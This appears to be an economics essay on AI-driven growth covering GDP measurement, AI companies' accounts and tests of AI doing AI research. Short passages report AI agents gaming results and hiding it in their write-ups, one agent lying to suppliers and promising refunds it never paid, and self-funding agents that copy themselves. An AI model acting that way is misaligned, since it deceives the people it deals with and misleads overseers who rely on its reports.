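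In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and payments for labour about 60%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and they get most of it by doing work that firms need. If AI replaced that work, GDP could keep rising while production shifted towards what AI operations need. Eventually, almost all economic activity might consist of building computing infrastructure and running calculations that no human understands or has any use for.

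In the milder version of this scenario, people remain well off through ownership or government transfers but lose influence over what the economy produces. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or firms stop maintaining the supply chains that people need to survive.

Low wages alone would not bring this about, because people who owned the machines could still spend the income from them on themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners would come under pressure to let AI make more of their decisions about investment and suppliers, since firms that insisted on close human oversight would fall behind. Some AI systems might effectively own themselves. People might not be able to rely on government transfers either, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

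The argument rests on incentives, not on estimates of how quickly people would lose control. If people consumed 3% of their wealth a year, their share of ownership could halve in 23 years, but only if they were competing with owners who consumed nothing. AI agents that make purchases today spend money that belongs to people or firms. As long as this is true, machine customers would take wealth away from people as a whole only if their owners lost control of them. Even if owners kept control, most people might own very little of that wealth.

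## New services and measured growth

The owners on Alex Imas's island stopped buying at ten fish and ten coconuts a day, however much their machines could produce. People tire of more of the same, so an economy that grows for human customers has to keep offering them new things. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, give the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich when he died of an infection in 1836. He could have bought more of the goods then on sale, but antibiotics did not yet exist.

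AI could help to invent many new goods and services. How much growth they would add depends partly on how statisticians measure growth.

### New goods and new tasks

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, growth comes from research that adds new varieties of goods. Romer's varieties are inputs for firms, but the same reasoning applies to consumers. Suppose a person divides 100 units equally among all available goods, and the benefit from each good is the square root of its quantity. With one good, the total benefit is 10; with four goods, it is 20; and with 100 goods, it is 100.

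To keep growth steady in this kind of model, researchers must invent more goods every year, because ten new goods add 10% to a list of 100 but only 1% to a list of 1,000. In Romer's model, they can do this because their productivity rises in proportion to the number of goods already invented. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, objects that the exponent linking past inventions to research productivity must then be exactly one, while almost all estimates from real industries are well below one.

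Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo applied a similar idea to work in 2018. In their model, technology automates old tasks while creating new ones for people, such as web development and data science. Trammell and Korinek warn that full automation may therefore be further away than it looks when measured, as Jones and Tonetti did, by how fast machines take over a fixed list of tasks.

But new tasks protect human work only while machines cannot do them. Trammell and Korinek point out that people have a finite set of abilities. Machines that matched all of them could also do any job invented later. New services could still add to growth, but they would no longer create work that only people can do.

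### How statisticians measure growth

Real GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of all goods and services, weighted by how much people spend on each. If phones account for 20% of spending and their output rises by 1%, they add 0.2 percentage points to growth. Statisticians update the weights regularly and multiply the yearly results together, a method called chain-weighting.

Statisticians update the price weights used to measure growth because old prices can give absurd results. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) imagines that the oceans turn into orange juice. At last year's prices, the economy would seem to have grown enormously, but the only gain would be free juice for people near the coast. With updated weights, juice would soon count for almost nothing in measured growth.

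The same thing happens to any good that becomes very cheap, unless people buy so much more of it that they spend as much as before. In *What do GDP growth curves really mean*, John Wentworth concludes that real GDP growth mostly tracks the production of goods that technology has not revolutionised.

### Trammell's two goods

Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, shows how far this can go in an economy where machines do all the work. There are two goods, an old one and a new one, and each person's well-being is

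U = ln(old) + new

An extra unit of the new good always adds 1 to well-being. An extra unit of the old good adds less as people have more of it, and adds 1 when they have exactly one unit.

1. Before year 0, only the old good exists, and its output grows by 2% a year.
2. In year 0, when each person has one unit of the old good, a breakthrough automates all production and makes the new good possible. Both goods cost the same, and productivity in both grows by 30% a year. Since more of the old good would now be worth less than the new one, all the extra capacity goes into the new good.
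3. From year 14, productivity in the old good grows by 100% a year, while productivity in the new good stays the same.

The table follows from these assumptions, with growth compounding continuously.

| Year | Old good | New good | GDP growth from then on | GDP (year 0 = 1) | GDP if the new good did not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.8 | – | 2% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 1 | 1 |
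| 7 | 1 | 7.2 | 30% | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 14 | 1 | 66 | 1.5% | 67 | 67 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 66 | 1.5% | 68 | 181 |
| 20 | 403 | 66 | 1.5% | 73 | 27,000 |
| 24 | 22,000 | 66 | 1.5% | 78 | 1.5 million |

By year 14, people spend only 1/67 of their money on the old good, so its 100% growth adds 1.5 points to GDP growth. GDP now grows more slowly than it did before the breakthrough, although output of the old good more than doubles every year.

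People are still better off than they would be without the new good. They choose to buy it even though they could stop at any time and have as much of the old good as they would have had otherwise. Statisticians also haven't missed a benefit from its launch, which is the usual complaint about new goods and GDP, because the new good is at first so expensive that nobody wants to buy it.

GDP grows 67-fold in 14 years before it slows, a boom nobody would overlook. In this example, the boom also gives the new good its large share of spending.

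### How preferences shape the result

The slowdown depends on the logarithm in the formula for well-being. Each time output of the old good doubles, an extra unit becomes worth half as much, so people keep spending 1/67 of their money on it. If growth in the old good accelerated, GDP growth would accelerate too, though GDP would grow only 1/67 as fast as the old good. But if the benefit from the old good approached a ceiling, its share of spending could fall toward zero. GDP growth could then also fall to zero, even while output of the old good grew explosively.

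Trammell and Jones assume that every good has such a ceiling. In their example, productivity grows by 5% a year in food and by 1% in string quartets. People start with only food, and once someone invents quartets, they gradually shift their spending to quartets. GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%, with no boom beforehand.

GDP in such an economy also depends on the order of events. If quartets appear and later vanish, people end up with only food, just as if quartets had never been invented. But measured GDP ends up lower than it would have without them, because it grew more slowly while quartets existed and fell when they disappeared.

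New goods could hold growth down indefinitely if they kept coming. Suppose productivity in the new good eventually takes off, but by then people are tiring of it and shifting their spending to a third, slow-growing good. If this keeps happening, GDP never grows fast, even though every good does at some point.

In his 2026 essay, Trammell works out an extreme version in which one good after another becomes free. He compares this to digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, which already cost nothing, so readers spend their money on new books. GDP in this model grows at a constant 400% per period, which would be 2% a year if a period lasted 200 years.

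Trammell gives two reasons why more variety might mean slower growth. First, researchers have to divide their time. If research on a single good would raise its productivity by 5% a year, spreading the effort over ten goods might raise each by 0.5%, and people might still prefer to have the ten. Second, producers often learn by making things, and they make little of a new good while it is expensive.

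Trammell thinks growth is about equally likely to peak above or below ten times its current rate. It could peak far higher because self-replicating machines might multiply very quickly. For comparison, some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year.

### Is automation responsible?

In the discussion under Trammell's 2025 post, Jess Riedel objects that the result comes from the shape of people's preferences and has little to do with automation. In Riedel's version, the second good has always existed, but nobody buys it until they have enough of the first, and productivity in making it grows more slowly. GDP growth then falls as people get richer, without any automation, and a one-time jump in productivity wouldn't prevent this. Riedel sees this as essentially the Baumol effect, in which slow-growing sectors absorb more and more spending. On this view, past growth is a reasonable guide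 to future growth, because there is no particular reason for people's preferences to reach a turning point just when AI arrives.

Trammell agrees that a good would have the same effect if it had always been possible but too expensive. He wanted to show that such a drag on growth, unlike the one from slow tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model, does not require any work that only people can do. But he disagrees about the timing. If the advances that automate production also make new goods possible, they could cause the shift in spending to come at the same time as automation.

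Riedel replies that automation usually means making existing things more cheaply, and he struggles to think of a product that people could never make without full automation. Trammell himself would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the boost from automation. He also notes that new goods would add to growth if their output grew faster than average. Trammell's example shows that full automation and slow GDP growth can occur together, but gives little reason to expect that they will.

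### Steady growth from a steady flow of new goods

In Horii's theory, a constant number of new goods each year is enough to keep GDP growing steadily, even if no good's output or quality grows exponentially.

In one of Horii's examples, a new medicine arrives every period. It costs 2 when it is new, 1 in the next period, and nothing after that.

| Medicine | Price now | Quantity last period | Quantity now |
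|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2 | – | 1 |
| One period old | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two periods old | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Older | 0 | 3 | 3 |

At current prices, this period's output is worth 4 and last period's was worth 1. GDP therefore quadruples every period, even though people never use more than three units of any medicine. If a period lasted 70 years, GDP would grow 2% a year.

Growth continues because consumers keep shifting their spending from old medicines to new ones. In Horii's example, the newest medicine always gets half of all spending, however many free ones there are. In Romer's model, by contrast, spending is split equally among all goods, so each new good matters less as the number of goods grows.

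Horii's full model gives a formula for growth in the long run:

growth = β × (ψ − ε)/(1 − ε)

Here β is how fast productivity rises for a brand-new good. The parameter ψ measures how much past improvements help with further ones, and if ψ is below one, a good improves more slowly as it ages. The parameter ε is the percentage by which people buy more of a good when its price falls by 1%. In one of Horii's numerical examples, β is 4%, ψ is 0.9 and ε is 0.8, so growth is 2% a year. If ε were 0.5, growth would be 3.2%. If ε were 0.9 or higher, growth would be zero, because people would keep spending too much on old goods that have almost stopped improving.

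The formula does not include the number of new goods per year. If research became 10% more productive, 10% more goods would arrive each year and growth would speed up for a while. Growth would then return to its old rate, because the stock of existing goods would eventually be 10% larger too. In this model, if AI doubled the number of new services people gain each year, the growth rate would not permanently change.

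### What a forecast has to specify

Whether new services can keep the economy growing depends on how people divide their spending between old goods and new services, as well as on how many new services appear. A constant number of new services each year is too few to sustain growth if old goods keep their share of spending, as in Romer's model, but it can be enough if spending shifts from old goods to new services.

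The forecast also depends on how quickly the new services get cheaper compared with everything else. Horii assumes that the newest goods improve fastest, while in Trammell's example string quartets improve more slowly than food. Real goods do not follow a single pattern. Trammell notes that semiconductors, which are fairly new, have grown faster than many old goods, such as musical performances. Some services may never become cheap because they need something scarce, such as a natural beach or the presence of a person. Trammell estimates a chance of about one in three that a good in fixed supply will permanently hold back GDP before growth has risen tenfold.

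Finally, the forecast depends on what people are assumed to want. Growth would not need new goods if people never tired of existing ones, but it does if the benefit from each good has a ceiling. It then matters whether people want new goods for what they do or only because they are new. In a version of Horii's model where people lose interest in older goods, GDP grows steadily while their well-being stays the same. In that version, advertising that draws people to newer products raises measured growth, even if the attraction is an illusion.

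### What to measure instead

GDP is still useful for comparing countries in the same year, or a boom with a recession, because the available goods are much the same. Trammell argues that it is a poor guide to which of two possible futures would be better. Indexes that combine it with health or education have the same weakness.

The right replacement depends on the question. Trammell suggests energy use as a measure of how quickly civilisation is using up the resources within its reach. To measure living standards, Trammell and Jones start from what people will pay to avoid a small risk of death. If people would each pay $1,370 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk, the "value of a statistical life" is $13.7 million, the latest figure from the US Department of Transportation. People pay more to stay alive when life has more to offer, including new goods and things that nobody sells. But richer people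 also pay more because they value each dollar less. Trammell and Jones correct for this with the interest rate:

growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + impatience − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, Trammell and Jones use 6.0%, 1% and 4.7%, which gives growth of 2.3% a year. They conclude that lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold, while the conventional method suggests it roughly doubled. But if the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, they would find that well-being had fallen by more than half. Even in their main estimate, well-being has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980.

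Another approach is to ask how much money people would need today to be as well off as people in the future. In Horii's example with 2% growth, GDP rises 55-fold in 200 years. But before the 200 years are over, people become better off than any amount of money spent on today's goods could make them, because there is a limit to what those goods can do for anyone.

The choice of measure matters for laws that take effect only when the economy reaches a set threshold. Trammell's example is a basic income that starts to expand once capital receives 80% of national income. If the trigger were GDP growth of 10% a year instead, an economy like the one with food and string quartets would never reach it, even if machines did all the work.

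## What AI companies and agents do with their earnings

An AI company closes the reinvestment loop if it earns more than it costs to serve its customers, spends the difference on compute and research, and gets AI that earns more as a result. As of late 2026, company accounts and experiments give some evidence on each step. The best accounts come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and had to publish its finances in October before selling shares to the public.

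### Anthropic's accounts

The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the company's compute bill. The last two rows of the table are estimates because the filing doesn't give those figures.

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Compute for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
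| Compute for free users, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

In 2026, the company used little more than a quarter of its compute to serve paying customers and about two thirds to make better AI or run Claude internally. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Not all of the research spending counts as reinvestment, because AI models lose their value quickly. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1*, models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If the company stopped developing new models, it would probably lose much of its business to competitors, so part of its research only maintains existing revenue. The 80% figure may overstate how fast models lose their value, though, because many customers switch to a new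 model when the old one would still meet their needs.

Until recently, investors paid for most of this. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs*, 2026). In the first half of 2026, its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, and it spent only $0.5 billion on equipment and other capital of its own. The company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

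In the third quarter, revenue rose 47% to $17 billion, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. In the filing, quoted by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Anthropic attributed the loss to two expenses. It rented $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than booking it years ahead, and it took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge and share-based pay, it would have made a profit of 15% of revenue, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

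Some of the gains also went to customers through price cuts and discounts, which Nolan reports reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The rest belongs to shareholders, though the company does not plan to pay dividends. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

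### What the outside money is for

If customers already cover most of Anthropic's costs, it needs investors mainly to pay for what it has promised to buy. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was about $2.5 billion. Its compute cost about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. Before paying for compute, it therefore earned about $12.5 billion, or $50 billion a year. At that rate, money from customers would cover about 70% of the coming year's compute commitments if Anthropic bought no other compute. Revenue would have to be about 40% higher to cover them all, if other costs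 rose in proportion.

The company raised $81 billion in a share sale in November, the most in any public offering. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together, these would cover the $70 billion due next year three times over. The commitments last until 2045, and the bills will rise as suppliers deliver more capacity. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once they are running.

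Anthropic rents its chips, so most of the physical capital appears in other companies' accounts. Amazon and Google sell Anthropic computing power, own stakes in it and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on that company's servers. The cloud company records $10 billion of sales, but no user of AI has paid for anything yet. Sales of compute can therefore rise well before AI produces any surplus to pay for it.

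OpenAI depends much more on investors. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion (Expansión, *OpenAI no logra generar los ingresos que esperaba*, 2026), and its operating loss was $13.5 billion (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). It spent about $2.35 for every dollar it earned.

OpenAI's revenue grew by about 50% in the third quarter and then stalled. At the end of November, annualised revenue was $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* attributes much of the shortfall to a poor reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If its losses stayed at the third-quarter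 level and were all in cash, that money would last about two and a half years.

Investors have become more cautious. OpenAI recently reduced the size of its latest funding round. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. News of OpenAI's stalled revenue contributed to another fall on 4 December, when South Korea's main share index dropped 5.2% and Japan's 2.7%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*. Anthropic's shares briefly fell below their offer price after the sale but were 45% above it by early December. So investors were still willing to pay for expansion but were choosing between companies. In Caballero's model, a boom leaves lasting capital behind only if investors remain willing to fund expansion for long enough.

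### How much AI's surplus could pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI together had third-quarter revenue equivalent to $108 billion a year. Even if serving customers cost them nothing, that revenue would cover only 11% of the roughly $1 trillion the world invests in AI each year.

A better estimate has to subtract costs. OnlyCFO's margin calculations imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development, including compute, in the first half of 2026. The company's operating loss was $0.7 billion, so without research it would have made a profit of $9.0 billion, or 55% of revenue. The share of this that was surplus depends on how much of the research only replaced ageing models. The table applies Anthropic's figures to both companies.

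| Part of research that replaces old models | Surplus as a share of revenue | Surplus per year | Share of world AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | $60 billion | 6% |
| Half | 26% | $28 billion | 3% |
| All | Below zero | None | 0% |

These figures overstate OpenAI's surplus, because its losses are far larger than Anthropic's. But they leave out what Google, Microsoft, Meta, Chinese developers and many smaller companies earn from AI. If these companies together earned as much surplus as the two in the table, AI could finance at most 12% of the investment. The rest has to come from older businesses such as search and advertising, from lenders, or from people buying shares.

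If we count only AI's own income, the economy is therefore far from breakaway in Edhan and Hellman's sense, where income from machines and AI pays for further automation. But the profits of search engines and online shops are also income from capital, so workers' wages may be paying for less of the expansion than the table suggests.

The position could also change quickly. If investment stayed at $1 trillion and none of the research counted as replacement, the two companies' revenue would have to rise about 17-fold for their surplus to cover all of that investment. Anthropic's revenue rose roughly 12-fold in the year to September, while OpenAI's has not risen since September.

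### Can AI do AI research?

The loop gets stronger if AI does part of the research itself, but two tests published in October 2026 seem to give conflicting results on how well AI can do this.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether AI agents could make a discovery comparable to a recent one by human researchers. The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI chose two models whose training data did not include the paper on this technique, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It cut them off from the internet, gave each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time, and asked for a new technique that beat a strong existing one. The agents had to come up with the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

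Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human technique. On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of the technique's gain, but its method also slowed training. At equal training time, and after Epoch AI removed gains that came from chance, Sol achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own. Checking such claims takes human researchers' time, which reduces the benefit of automating the rest of the research.

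Knowing the answer helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently seen the paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results.

The best AI did better than human experts on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests only the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The AI receives a fixed research problem and tells a separate coding agent what to run. Every model uses the same coding agent, so differences in programming ability don't affect the result. Each of the eight problems has a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever runs out first. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

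One measure of a researcher's skill is how much experimental compute they need to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning it could reach an expert's result with less than half the compute, although the uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' scores have doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

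The same test shows no speedup in the quality of the final results, with scores still doubling about every 15 months. The two findings are compatible because research results usually improve more and more slowly as a project goes on. Suppose each doubling of compute adds one point to the score. An AI that scores one point higher than an expert at every level of compute then needs only half as much compute to match the expert's score. One point may be a small improvement in quality, but halving the compute needed matters a lot if chips for experiments are scarce.

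The two tests disagree mainly because they give the AI different amounts of the work. In TasteVal, people have already chosen a worthwhile problem and a way to score the answer. Epoch AI's agents had to find an idea worth testing and carry it through, and a failure at any stage could ruin the result. Epoch AI also used only one research problem and models older than Opus 5.5, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of problem and from improvements in the models.

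Other evidence suggests that AI is weaker at deciding what to study. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. In the two case studies of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering for unpublished research projects, but the original researchers rejected the results.

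### How much faster AI companies are working

AI can speed up research without completing whole projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often OpenAI's agents can finish the company's research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The rate varies with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users.

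The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at customer prices, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. The compute presumably costs OpenAI less, because list prices include its margin. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a small randomised trial. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial compared two AI models, so working without AI might have been slower still. The task also had an obvious measure of success, and AI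 tends to do best on such tasks.

METR has also investigated Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that the company's AI is improving about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that AI could be improving itself without much human help within a year or so. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders cannot check this because the published report omits the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said in its amended filing that it may "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI.

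Doubling the speed of research would not necessarily make growth explode, since that also depends on how quickly returns to research diminish. Anthropic has also been spending far more on compute, so it is hard to separate the effects of compute from those of AI labour. The evidence that the loop can sustain itself would be much stronger if AI kept making research faster even after spending on chips and staff levelled off.

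### Agents that run shops

Some experiments let an agent manage a small business, including what to do with the money it takes in.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose the products, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people restocked the shelves. Customers talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800.

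Anthropic reported in December 2025 that newer models with better tools had largely stopped losing money. But in a trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, reporters persuaded the agent to give away much of its inventory, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also tests agents in a simulation called Vending-Bench. In its second version, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated a good strategy would make about $63,000. Opus 4.6 earned part of its money by promising refunds it never paid and lying to suppliers, tactics that could ruin a real shop.

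Agents that run vending machines reinvest their revenue in new stock. But extra stock soon stops raising sales because one machine has only so many customers, and the agent can't use its profit to open a second machine or buy itself more compute. A more capable agent therefore earns more from the same machine without starting a growth loop. Anthropic and its partner owned the real shop and bore its losses, while the money in the simulation belongs to nobody.

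Consumer agents mostly spend money rather than earn it. In December 2026, OpenAI made its Dots agents available to subscribers who pay $20 a month. The agents can make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). If an agent finds a flight that is $50 cheaper, the user keeps the savings and OpenAI collects the same subscription fee.

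In February 2026, the start-up Conway Research released Automaton, software for AI agents designed to pay for themselves. Each agent holds a cryptocurrency wallet and uses it to buy its own compute. It shuts down if the wallet runs empty, and it can use spare money to start copies of itself. Such an agent resembles the self-maintaining robots in Korinek's model. The software demonstrates that an agent can make these payments, but not that agents can regularly earn more than their compute costs. An AI system can't legally own property, so any surplus belongs to whoever set up the agent, even if that person never uses the wallet.

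### From AI spending to output

Building a data centre adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the AI in it ever produces anything useful. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025, although they made up about 4% of GDP. The 92% figure overstates how much this investment added to American output, partly because many of the chips are imported. If a $100 billion data centre contains $60 billion of imported equipment, it adds only $40 billion to American GDP. The figure also ignores that some of the money, workers and electricity would otherwise have gone to other projects.

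The loop eventually depends on AI raising output in the businesses that pay for it. The Federal Reserve staff's review found that this effect is still small across the whole economy. A larger effect should appear first in software, because programmers adopted AI early. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

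The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The two-task formula for slow and fast work can show what such a gap might imply. Suppose that making software consists of coding and everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If coding becomes 2.8 times as abundant and everything else stays the same, releases rise by 30% when coding has a weight of 36%. Even unlimited coding would then raise releases by only 56%. Demirer and colleagues did not make this calculation, which treats the 180% at the top of their range as typical. It also ignores differences in quality between releases,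 and a company might use AI to make each one better instead of making more.

AI is still unreliable at some of the other work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

Anthropic's existing customers spend about nine times as much with it as they did a year ago. OnlyCFO doubts that most of them are seeing enough extra revenue or savings to justify this. If a company pays $1 million for AI and sells no more than before, the AI developer's income rises by $1 million, but that money comes out of the customer's profits or wage bill. Customers may accept this for a while as they learn to use the technology. But AI revenue can keep growing only if they sell more or save at least as much on other costs as they spend on AI.
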